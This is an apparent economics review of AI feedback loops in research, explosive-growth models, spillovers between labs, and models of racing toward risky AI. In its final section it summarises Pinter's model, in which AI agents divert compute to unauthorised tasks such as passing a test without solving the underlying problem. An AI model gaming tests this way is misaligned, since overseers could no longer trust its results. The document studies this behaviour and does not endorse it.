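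Burtsev independently derives a similar condition by comparing the gain from better AI with the rate at which research gets harder. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, the loop gain never reaches one, but feedback still shortens the time to an early AI capability milestone from 24 years to about 21, and to a more demanding one from 96 years to 74. The later milestone moves much more because the gains have longer to compound.

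Rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop gain is above one. In Burtsev's model, a lab that buys more compute can progress faster without changing its loop gain. A loop gain slightly above one may also look like ordinary progress at first. To tell the difference, one would need to know whether each improvement in AI helps produce the next by more than the rising difficulty of research hinders it.

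The loop also takes time, because a lab has to train, test and start using a new model before that model can help its researchers. If this takes six months and the loop gain is 1.5, Burtsev's formula implies that a small initial advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much research the lab does in the meantime. To double it sooner, the lab would have to shorten the cycle or raise the loop gain.

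### Narrow progress and growth spurts

Even if the loop gain is above one, AI might not improve faster at most of the jobs customers want done. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so a model might become extremely good at speeding up training code while making little progress at work where success is harder to check.

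For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the effect of better algorithms on them must not weaken too quickly. It could weaken if general work requires data that labs don't have. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with the fastest progress in fields such as software and mathematics. But an AI system working on a narrow test might discover a much better way for models to learn, which would then improve broad capabilities as well.

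Acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces it only to 50.5, because the other process now uses nearly all the compute. Some algorithms also have a limit on how efficient they can become. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

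Cheaper inference creates another feedback loop, because a lab can then run more AI for research. This might push the combined loop gain above one even if better training methods alone would not. The loop from cheaper inference looks weak so far. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found some improvements cheaply, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars brought almost nothing. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer.

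Some algorithms are useful only in large training runs, so improving them may not help a lab whose compute is fixed. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms add nothing until the lab has more compute for training. But labs may have found algorithms of this kind because their compute was growing so fast. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount of compute.

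Cunningham and colleagues don't give a probability that acceleration will start. They cite a 2025 exercise in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. They also point to political obstacles. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even a strong software feedback loop could therefore slow down for lack of compute.

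### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

More capable AI can also pay for that compute by raising output, some of which buys chips to train models and to run experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include such feedback loops in an extended model, but their calibration omits them because they expect this feedback to work more slowly. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek make the loops central to their model.

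Davidson and colleagues consider software research, hardware research and research that raises productivity generally. AI can help with all three and with producing ordinary goods and services. Better software lets the same chip do more AI work, and better hardware provides more computing power for the same money. General research makes the economy richer, so it can buy more chips. Each kind of progress increases the AI labour available for the other two.

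Like Liu and Ma's model of patents, this is an innovation network, but one that can produce more research labour for itself.

Growth becomes explosive if

*f*ᵧ + *f*ₛ/βₛ + *f*ₕ/βₕ + *f*ₐ/[(1 − α)βₐ] > 1.

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does, in ordinary production (y), software research (s), hardware research (h) and general research (a). Each β measures how quickly a field gets harder. After a 1 per cent improvement, the field needs β per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. In the notation of the Jones model with λ equal to one, β is 1 − φ. The share of output that goes to capital is α, so labour's share is 1 − α.

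The formula traces the effect of an extra 1 per cent of AI labour through every loop. If AI does a share *f*ₛ of software research, the extra labour raises research effort by *f*ₛ per cent. Software eventually improves by *f*ₛ/βₛ per cent, and the same chips can then do that much more AI work. Hardware works in the same way. General research raises productivity by *f*ₐ/βₐ per cent, and the economy invests part of the extra output in buildings and equipment, which raises output further. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this effect. The extra AI labour in ordinary production adds another *f*ᵧ per cent to output.

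This extra software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips becomes new AI labour. If the initial 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1 per cent, each round is larger than the last. The sum is therefore the loop gain for the whole network. Its last term is the condition from Aghion and colleagues with σ equal to one, so their single loop is one of the four in this network.

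Davidson and colleagues set βₛ at 1, βₕ at 0.2, βₐ at 3.1 and 1 − α at 0.6. With these values, full automation would contribute 1 to the loop gain from ordinary production, 1 from software, 5 from hardware and about 0.54 from general research. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, the loop gain would be 7.54 times that share, and would reach the threshold of one when the share was about 13 per cent.

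| Where AI does the same share of tasks | Loop gain with full automation | Share needed for explosive growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production and all three kinds of research | 7.54 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | More than 100% |
| General research only | 0.54 | Impossible |

These low thresholds depend heavily on the assumed return to hardware research. A βₕ of 0.2 means that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes chips 5 per cent better, an exceptionally high return. If βₕ were 0.5, the threshold for automating everything equally would rise from 13 to 22 per cent, and the threshold for hardware alone from 20 to 50 per cent. Past progress in chips may be a poor guide to future progress if physical limits start to slow improvement, the kind of obstacle Aghion and colleagues had in mind.

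The thresholds also require the tasks AI does to remain as important to research overall. Suppose AI does 20 per cent of hardware research, but the remaining tasks still need people and become a bottleneck. Additional AI labour would then contribute less and less, and a loop gain that started at one would fall. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding because automation has to continue after growth starts to accelerate.

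The thresholds show which way growth will move, but not when. The speed of that change depends on how quickly each part of the network responds. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, and an economy may take decades to accumulate the capital that higher productivity supports.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues studied that speed with a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years.

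On their figures, full automation of software research contributes exactly one to the loop gain, which by itself would keep progress growing exponentially at a constant rate. Automating 5 per cent of the other sectors adds 0.05 from ordinary production, 0.25 from hardware and about 0.03 from general research, for a total of 1.33. Hardware therefore contributes about three quarters of the excess over one, even though AI does only 5 per cent of hardware research.

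The result is sensitive to how quickly software research gets harder. If βₛ were 1.5 instead of 1, full automation of software research would contribute only 0.67, and the total would fall to just below one. A singularity would then never occur unless AI also took over more work elsewhere. The available data on software research may not be precise enough to distinguish the two values.

Full automation of software research is also an assumed starting point, so the six years don't include the time labs might need to reach it. If large experiments remain essential, a lab without any human researchers could still have to wait for chips. An infinite result should not be taken literally, since shortages of energy or materials would stop growth long before that point.

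The simulation is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop gain is probably below one. That finding is for a loop in which people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and colleagues calculate what would happen if people no longer did. Both use the same return to software research, since a βₛ of 1 means that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes software 1 per cent better.

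The models differ in how much extra AI labour they equate with better software. Davidson and colleagues treat 1 per cent better software as equivalent to 1 per cent more AI labour. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency is equivalent to between 1 and 2 per cent more AI labour, because it makes each AI researcher more capable. In that case, if AI labour accounted for half of all software research effort, the loop gain might already reach one without any help from hardware. But this depends on old estimates of how capability compares with extra copies, and on labs being able to use all that labour.

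Neither paper describes who would receive the gains. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, output can represent either the whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company, and the condition for acceleration is the same in both cases. Davidson and colleagues divide research by field instead of by owner, so a loop gain of 1.33 could occur with any amount of knowledge spillover, including none.

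## When the feedback loop widens the gap between social and private returns

The feedback loop widens the gap between social and private returns when a lab's discoveries leak to rivals that have their own feedback loops.

### What happens to a leaked discovery

If the loop gain, *G*, is 0.6, research that directly raises a lab's algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent eventually raises it by 1/(1 − *G*), or 2.5, per cent. If no knowledge leaks from the lab, the loop multiplies both the private and social returns by 2.5 and creates no knowledge externality.

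Now suppose that 30 per cent of what the lab discovers leaks to a company that trains models but doesn't use AI in its own research. That company gains 0.3 per cent if the lab has no loop and 0.75 per cent if it does. The company gains more with the loop, but its gain is still 30 per cent of the lab's, so the ratio of social to private return stays at 1.3.

The ratio changes if the leak reaches a rival that also does research with AI. The rival's loop amplifies what it has learned, and some of the resulting discoveries leak back to the first lab. A two-lab version of the network that Burtsev describes can illustrate this with invented numbers. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the discoveries that eventually result at each lab, *e* the extra effort by lab 1, and σ the leakage share. Then

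*a*₁ = *e* + *G*(*a*₁ + σ*a*₂)

*a*₂ = *G*(*a*₂ + σ*a*₁).

The brackets contain each lab's usable gain, which is its own discoveries plus whatever leaks from the other lab. Solving the two equations gives the rival's usable gain as a fraction of lab 1's:

σ/(1 − *G* + *G*σ²).

With a leakage share of 0.3 and effort that directly yields a 1 per cent improvement, the results are:

| Loop gain of each lab | Lab 1's usable gain | Rival's usable gain | Rival's gain relative to lab 1's |
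| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.30% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 1.51% | 0.62% | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 3.56% | 2.35% | 0.66 |

The rival's share of the benefit grows with each turn of the loop, even though the leakage share stays the same. When *G* is 0.6, the rival first gains 0.30 per cent while lab 1 gains 1 per cent. On the next turn, the rival's own loop adds 0.18 per cent and leakage from lab 1 adds another 0.18 per cent, for a total of 0.36 per cent against lab 1's 0.65. On the turn after that, the rival gains 0.33 per cent against lab 1's 0.46.

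If the two labs have different loop gains, the *G* in the formula is the rival's. Lab 1's own loop multiplies both labs' gains by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ratio. A leading lab with a very strong loop would therefore not widen the ratio if its rivals had too few chips to do much AI research. If the rivals' loop gain were 0.3, the ratio would be 0.41 however strong the leader's loop was.

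The ratio determines how large a subsidy would make the lab do the right amount of research. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* shows that nothing else about the two returns affects this subsidy, provided that research costs society the same as it costs the lab. In the example, as *G* goes from zero to 0.6, the social return rises from 1.30 to 1.66 times the private return, and the subsidy rises from 23 to 40 per cent of the cost of research. These subsidies don't allow for any harm that faster progress might do.

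The example compares percentage gains and treats a given percentage as worth the same to both labs. If the rival were half lab 1's size, the same percentage saving would be worth half as much to it, and the ratio measured in money would be 0.33 rather than 0.66. The rival in the example also gets its extra discoveries free, because better AI makes its existing staff and chips more productive. If it had to buy more chips to exploit the leak, their cost would reduce its gain.

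### Loop gain for a lab and for an industry

Estimating loop gain from industry-wide data gives *G*(1 + σ) in this example, not *G*. When both labs improve by 1 per cent, each can use its own improvement and 30 per cent of the other's, so each loop works on 1.3 per cent and the industry gets back 1.3 times as much as one lab would alone. *G*(1 + σ) must be below one, or the two labs would accelerate together and the totals in the table would be infinite.

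Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 0.6 is probably closer to the industry figure. It is based on growth in algorithmic efficiency across many developers, who use each other's ideas, although its figure for AI's effect on research comes from one company's staff. If *G*(1 + σ) is 0.6 and σ is 0.3, *G* is only 0.46. The rival then gains 0.52 times as much as lab 1, instead of 0.66.

More labs would increase the total benefit to outsiders. With three labs, an industry loop gain of 0.6 and 30 per cent leakage between each pair, lab 1's two rivals together would gain slightly more than lab 1. Without feedback loops, they would gain 0.6 times as much as lab 1.

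In the two-lab example, the loop can raise the ratio of social to private return from 1.3 to almost 2, but no further. As *G*(1 + σ) approaches one, both labs' gains grow without limit and the rival's gain approaches lab 1's.

### Secrecy

A lab may guard its research more carefully as that research becomes more valuable, and this can undo the widening of the gap. Without a feedback loop, the rival's relative gain is 0.30. When *G* is 0.6, the gain falls below that level if the leakage share drops below about 0.12, which would require Lab 1 to stop about three fifths of the original leaks.

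Even then, the rival would gain more in absolute terms than it would without feedback loops. When leaks are small, its gain is roughly σ/(1 − *G*)², because lab 1's loop amplifies the discovery and then the rival's loop amplifies it again. The leakage share would have to be below 0.05 to keep the rival's gain to the original 0.30 per cent.

This kind of secrecy narrows the gap by reducing the benefit to society. With *G* at 0.6, the two labs together gain 5.9 per cent from the extra research when leakage is 30 per cent, 3.4 per cent when it is 12 per cent, and 2.5 per cent when there is none. Lab 1 loses too, because some of what its rival built on its discoveries would have leaked back to it.

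Whether lab 1 would choose secrecy depends on how much profit a lead brings. Suppose each dollar of usable gain it has over its rival also takes *b* dollars of profit from the rival. Without loops, lab 1 would prefer complete secrecy to 30 per cent leakage for any positive *b*. With *G* at 0.6, *b* would have to exceed about 0.82, because so much of the leaked knowledge comes back in improved form. If the rival leaked nothing, lab 1 would get nothing back and would have more reason to choose secrecy.

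*Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (2019) models firms that choose how much to interact, knowing that they may learn others' secrets and give away their own. Spillovers still lead these firms to invest too little, but the loss is large only when they interact a great deal. When they interact little, slightly more research by each firm helps the others much less. Adding innovators who don't care about secrecy, such as academics or open-source developers, is enough to make learning and innovation as fast as among very open firms. The model doesn't include AI research, but it suggests that a few open developers could keep ideas spreading through an otherwise secretive industry, so leakage would depend on more than the leading labs' own precautions.

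### Profits, customers and time

Knowledge that leaks between labs causes only part of the gap. The next table adds other effects to the two-lab example one at a time. σ is still 0.3, and the effect sizes are invented.

| Ratio of social to private return | No loop | *G* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage only | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| Each dollar of lead also takes 50 cents of profit from the rival | 0.96 | 1.42 |
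| Customers keep 50 cents for each dollar either lab gains | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Each turn of the loop and each leak takes a year, and everyone discounts at 20 per cent | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| The rival pays lab 1 for half of its gain | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Without a loop, business stealing slightly outweighs the leaks in this example, so lab 1 does too much research. A strong loop leads it to do too little, because the leaks help the rival keep up and lab 1's lead grows less than the total benefit does.

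Without leaks, a stronger loop would increase Lab 1's lead, and the profit it took from its rival, in proportion to the lab's own gain. The social return would stay at two thirds of the private return, but the gap between them would grow from 50 cents to $1.25 for each dollar of initial improvement. Secrecy can therefore turn a loop that justifies more research into one that magnifies overinvestment.

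Treating stolen business as a pure transfer is a simplification because, as *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* points out, competing companies charge different markups over cost. Suppose chips are scarce and each rents for $1 an hour. A small lab uses that hour to produce services that sell for $1.20, while a large lab produces services that sell for $1.50. If the small lab improves its model and attracts enough customers to take over one of the large lab's chips, society loses services worth 30 cents an hour, which the small lab doesn't count. If the large lab improved its model and took over one of the small lab's chips instead, society would gain 30 cents an hour.

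Among listed American companies in 2015, this effect was worth more than a tenth of the private return for innovators that made 56 per cent of sales. It was negative on average for companies with less than 5 per cent of their market. Including it also changes the estimate for ordinary research. With the spillovers that Bloom and colleagues found, the social return is 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under their own method in the same model economy. The figures differ mainly because the older method counts all of the rivals' losses as part of the innovator's private return. The revised figure depends on a model of how companies set prices, but the accounting for business stealing can matter more than the whole effect of the loop in the two-lab example.

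Customers' gains raise the ratio in the table by half with or without a loop, but customers gain more in money terms when the loop is strong, even if the lab leaks nothing. The same study measures part of this benefit. A company that finds a cheaper way to produce something profits from the saving on its current output, but it doesn't collect the full value of the extra output the discovery makes possible. The uncollected part averages 14 or 26 per cent of the saving, depending on how one measures markups. Nearly half of it comes from markups that other companies add further along the supply chain, as a software company might when it builds a product on a lab's model.

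Customers benefit only if the feedback loop improves something they use. If it mainly produces narrow capabilities that help with AI research, customers may have to wait for the benefits, while rival labs can use a leaked method immediately.

Delay weakens the effect because much of the rival's gain comes from later turns of the loop. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, the loop raises the rival's relative gain from 0.25 to 0.47, instead of from 0.30 to 0.66. Delay can also create a gap without any leakage if the lab is less patient than society. If each turn takes a year and *G* is 0.6, a lab that discounts at 20 per cent values the whole series of improvements at 2.0 times the first one, while a society that discounts at 5 per cent values it at 2.3 times. This gap is an externality only if the lab is impatient because it expects a rival to take the later profits. If the lab is impatient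 because it pays high interest to investors, no outsider receives an unpaid benefit.

### Selling AI to other researchers

A lab can also charge other researchers to use its AI, which turns part of what would be a spillover into revenue. How much it can collect depends on how much the buyers value better AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, including AI. A small improvement in the machines speeds up the team's research in proportion to the machines' share of the budget. If machines account for a fifth of the budget and become 10 per cent more productive at the same price, research speeds up by about 2 per cent. Only the machines' price relative to their productivity matters, so if the price also rises by 10 per cent, the team gains nothing. The seller then receives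 all the value that the improvement would have given the team, and no externality arises between them.

Competition between sellers usually leaves buyers with some of the gain. That gain shrinks if AI keeps improving at the same tasks, because the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck and a smaller share of the budget goes to machines. Buyers keep benefiting as much only if AI takes over more of the tasks.

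Even an AI lab that could charge each buyer the full value of its AI to that buyer would miss some of the social return. A drug company will pay no more for AI than the resulting research is worth to the company. If the research is worth $4 million to society and $1 million to the company, the lab can charge at most $1 million. The other $3 million goes to patients and other companies, which are not part of the sale.

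Selling the same AI to competing researchers can widen that second gap. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies companies that use AI and people to combine existing ideas into new products. A successful company has a monopoly until another company improves on its product. AI helps a company make discoveries, but it also helps competitors replace its products sooner.

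If AI speeds up the replacement of innovations, it lowers the private return to each one. Suppose an innovation earns its owner $1 million a year until someone replaces it, and gives society $1 million a year permanently. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the social value is $20 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance of replacement each year, the private value is about $4 million. If AI doubles that chance, the private value falls to about $2.2 million. The social value is still $20 million, so the owner receives a ninth of it instead of a fifth.

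In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, the threat of early replacement also affects the kind of research companies do. Combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but leads to larger advances. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies may at first attempt more distant combinations, because AI makes them easier. Beyond some point, the threat can push companies back to small improvements. Companies ignore the opportunities that a radical discovery creates for later researchers, so under some conditions their research is more cautious than is best for society. The model produces this result without the feedback loop, since its AI takes over a given share of tasks and does not improve itself. But if the loop made the AI sold to researchers improve faster, companies would become too cautious sooner.

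AI labs may buy little research help from one another, partly because of terms like Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models. A lab can earn money by selling to chemists and software companies, but not from rivals that pick up its methods for free.

### Research compute and customer compute

The feedback loop widens the gap between social and private returns much more for compute used in research than for compute used to serve customers. Research produces methods that rivals can copy and use in their own feedback loops, while answering customers' questions usually doesn't.

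If customers keep 50 cents for every dollar the lab gains, a chip that serves them has a social return of 1.5 times its private return. With 30 per cent leakage, this ratio for a research chip is 1.95 without a feedback loop and 2.49 with *G* at 0.6. A profitable lab divides its chips so that the last one in each use earns it the same amount. With the loop, the last research chip would then be worth 1.66 times as much to society as the last customer chip, so the lab would assign too few chips to research. A subsidy for all AI compute wouldn't correct this, because it would make both uses cheaper.

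Serving customers can still speed up research through the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which an AI company uses its revenue to buy more chips and data. But the company receives the revenue and decides how to spend it, so its private return already includes this part of the loop. If its purchases raise the price of chips, other buyers lose what chip makers gain, which is a transfer like business stealing.

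The distinction is less clear when the customer is a researcher. A lab counts a chip that runs its model for a university biologist as customer compute, but the biologist's work may lead to discoveries that spread well beyond the university. Training a model for release is also a mixed case. Most of the chips are used to apply known methods to the lab's own product, and the run has spillovers only if researchers learn something from it that others can use.

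These comparisons count only benefits. Using chips for research may add more to the risks of rapid progress than using them to serve customers, which would weaken or reverse the case for moving chips into research.

### Research benefits in the GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy with a gap between social and private returns. In the simulation, spending on chips and on hardware and software research makes AI more capable, and AI takes over more of the economy's work. The extra output can pay for further investment.

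In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much the world spends on each kind of investment to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. The planner counts every benefit of research, whoever receives it, so the standard version of the model would invest more in research than companies that keep only part of the benefit. To correct for this, users can turn on a "research wedge", ξ. At the default value of 8, the planner treats $8 billion of research as though it would accomplish only as much as $1 billion. Users can choose any value from 2 to 20. The planner follows its original plan even as research turns out better than it expected.

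A wedge of 8 doesn't mean that the social return is eight times the private return. In *GATE*, 1 per cent more spending on software research raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only about 0.14 per cent. Dividing the spending by 8 therefore reduces the growth that the planner expects, and the expected benefit of another dollar, by only about a quarter. (The formula printed in the paper for this benefit omits a factor of 1/ξ. Without that factor, a larger wedge would make research look more attractive, which is the opposite of what the text describes.)

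The small reduction may help explain why the wedge, on its own, barely changes investment in 2025 in the simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Research also starts as a small part of AI spending in the model, with $5 billion a year for software research compared with $200 billion for chips, and the wedge doesn't directly affect how the planner values buying chips.

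Uncertainty has a larger effect. With the wedge set at 10, Potlogea and Ho found that a 50 per cent chance that AI could never do more than 30 per cent of tasks cut the planner's initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. When they also assumed that workers could not move to other tasks after AI took over their own, the economy still grew by 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, whereas in the standard version growth could exceed 20 per cent a year with only 30 per cent of tasks automated.

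In this model, even a large wedge delays rapid growth without preventing it. But the model is a poor guide to how much the world should have spent. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, and it predicts 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They doubt that externalities explain most of the difference between the model's optimal investment and actual investment.

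*GATE* also can't show whether AI research has an unusually large externality. In its model, AI does ordinary work but does not automate research, so there is no feedback loop through AI researchers. The wedge represents ordinary spillovers and stays the same size as AI improves, whereas in the two-lab example the ratio of social to private return rises from 1.30 to 1.66 as the loop gets stronger. A version of *GATE* that included this effect would need a wedge that changed as AI took over research.

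A model would also need to include competing companies. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that the market could make the same choices as a social planner if inventors could charge for all the benefits of their research and other markets worked well. He adds that a race for a monopoly could act like a subsidy, because companies might overinvest early to improve their chances of winning. If AI research creates dangers that companies ignore, slower progress could be better for society. A wedge that always makes research look less valuable can't represent either the race or the ignored dangers.

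### Is the loop anything new?

Many technologies help improve themselves. Machinists use machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design faster ones. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if recursive self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could cover "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity".

A serious objection to the idea of an extra externality is that adding a special allowance for AI's feedback loop to existing estimates of research spillovers could count the same benefit twice. When Lucking and colleagues estimated how much companies gain from each other's research, many of those companies were already using computers to develop computers. If a chip company learned something from a competitor and used it to design its next chip sooner, that later benefit could show up in its measured output.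 Liu and Ma's patent network likewise includes repeated benefits within and between fields.

AI may create a smaller externality than older technologies with feedback loops. A machine-tool maker sells to many other manufacturers, and some of the improvements they make with its tools benefit people who never pay the toolmaker. An AI lab can use its best model internally to improve that model, then keep the improved version for itself.

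The objection is right that AI's loop does not create a new kind of externality. But existing estimates average over many industries and decades, so they include loops only at their past strength. The rival's relative gain also rises faster as the loop gets stronger. With 30 per cent leakage, raising *G* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases that gain from 0.33 to 0.37. Raising *G* from 0.6 to 0.7 increases it from 0.66 to 0.83, more than four times as large a change. If the loop in AI is stronger than in most earlier research, or is strengthening quickly, the historical average will understate how much a leak is worth to a rival.

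This reply depends on rivals having strong loops and continuing to learn from one another. If few labs can use the leaks, it also implies only a modest increase in the gap. In the two-lab example, even a loop gain of 0.6 raises the ratio of social to private return by about 28 per cent, and existing estimates for ordinary research differ by far more than that.

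## Models in which companies invest too much in AI research

A lab that speeds up its research can harm others even while its discoveries help them. It may win a commercial prize that a rival would otherwise have won, add to a shared risk of catastrophe, or force society to adapt faster than it easily can. If these harms outweigh the benefits of leaked knowledge and better products, the private return to research exceeds the social return, and a subsidy would worsen the overinvestment.

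### A prize and a shared danger

Gan models the prize and the danger together. The labs begin with an AI model that can automate machine-learning engineering, and race to build one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the race. It uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Gan's model includes the feedback loop by making the same compute produce research ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start.

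The danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both risks. In Gan's main case, a year of it cuts the risk at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to the risk from the models it already has. If labs learned nothing from safety research, none of them would gain by slowing down.

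A lab's payoff is

chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for the time taken × (*B* + *p*Π).

*B* is what the lab is worth without the prize, Π is the value of commercial leadership, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. *p* depends only on how far ahead of or behind its rivals the lab finishes. A year's head start multiplies the lab's odds of beating each rival by 2.5, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

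Suppose three labs consider a one-month delay. Gan calls the resulting fall in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) the "value of a month". If the labs decide together, they accept the delay when it lowers the hazard by more than their monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent. The delay does not reduce their combined chance of winning the prize, because one of them will win it in any case.

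A lab that decides alone loses the same 0.25 per cent, plus another 2.5 per cent because its chance of the prize falls. It also gets only a third of the reduction in hazard, since its two rivals stay as dangerous as before. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before the lab will slow down. Gan calls this minimum the lab's hurdle. In general,

hurdle for a racing lab = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

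where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of the labs' combined value. For labs that decide together, the hurdle is just *r*. The difference between the two is the racing wedge. Here it consists of 0.5 percentage points from the shared hazard and 7.5 from the contest.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
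| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality remains, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after removing the hazard externality closes only the remaining 39 per cent, so the average across the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage responds three times as strongly to any private reward for speed.

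The contest's large role is close to an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research. He then chooses κ to produce that share. Impatience and the shared hazard can't fully explain such fast racing in this scenario, so the contest has to explain the rest. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If that probability is below about 12 per cent, the other two forces alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5 and 10 per cent, although those surveys did not ask about a race this fast.

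The common rule also serves the labs' interests, which differ from society's. It does not account for customers, who would wait more than four extra years for the best models, or for people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. Counting customers would favour a faster pace and counting the other victims would favour a slower one, so 69 months is not an estimate of what would be best for everyone.

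### More labs, and labs that can react

In Gan's main case, more competition increases both research and risk. Two labs would use 11 per cent of their compute for research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent risk.

In this comparison, every new lab has its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, adding companies still makes development faster and less safe. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

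Labs might also slow down voluntarily if they can watch each other. The labs in Gan's model can't respond to each other this way, because each commits to one share of compute for the whole race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can stop development at any time and keep earning money from what they have already built. Only further development is dangerous. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, and is confident that the other is rational, they are very unlikely to race forever.

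*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a level of capability below which development is safe. This level rises as safety research advances. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. When it is high, they hold back even without a regulator. In between, either outcome can last, so the companies may need only enough assurance about each other to switch from racing to restraint. Restraint becomes harder if they can hide new capabilities until release. A moderate danger may therefore lead to more reckless behaviour than an extreme one.

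### Why publishing discoveries could slow labs

Gan finds that if every lab published each discovery immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward equally and could not improve its own chance of the prize. Since they would also face the same danger at the same time, one pace would be best for all of them.

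Spillovers usually cause harmful underinvestment by reducing the reward for research. In Gan's model this reduction is beneficial, because publication takes away a lead that was rewarded too highly. Leaks are harmful when they discourage a lab from creating value, but beneficial when they discourage it from taking a rival's prize or endangering everyone.

Publication works so well in the model partly because research doesn't reduce the labs' revenue. If labs could earn money by using their research chips to serve customers instead, each lab would prefer its rivals to do the research, and the pace could fall below the pace under the common rule.

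The result also holds only if companies publish all their discoveries immediately. A discovery that leaks after six months still gives its owner a lead, and then helps rivals use their own AI systems to improve AI. Partial leakage could speed up progress across the industry while removing little of the competition for a lead. Gan adds that labs would keep some research private and that foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published.

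### Too much AI capacity

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that companies overinvest even when they aren't racing each other. The model covers investment in AI capacity rather than AI research. Companies install computing power for AI agents, but the agents never improve or help build their successors, so the model lacks the feedback loop that would make AI research special.

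The agents can divert some of the computing power to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more they divert, the more likely it is that a common loss will destroy part of the whole economy's output. Pinter calculates the effect of every company installing a little more capacity, and divides the gap between social and private returns into three terms.

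The price effect arises because companies with more AI compete for the same workers and push up wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so agents that care partly about profit divert more. A wage rise normally just moves money from owners to workers, but here it also changes how the AI behaves. No single company takes that into account because its own effect on wages is tiny.

The direct risk effect is that more diversion raises the chance of a common loss, which falls on every company. The incentive effect is that this higher risk lowers the profit an agent can expect from useful work but not its reward for passing the test, so the agent diverts even more.

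All three terms are negative in an economy with one sector, as long as risk and diversion don't reinforce each other too strongly. In Pinter's illustration, the last unit of capacity brings society about 70 per cent of what it brings its owner, and the best amount of capacity is 14 per cent less than companies install. If companies hire workers before the agents choose what to do, the price effect disappears, but the other two effects still cause overinvestment.

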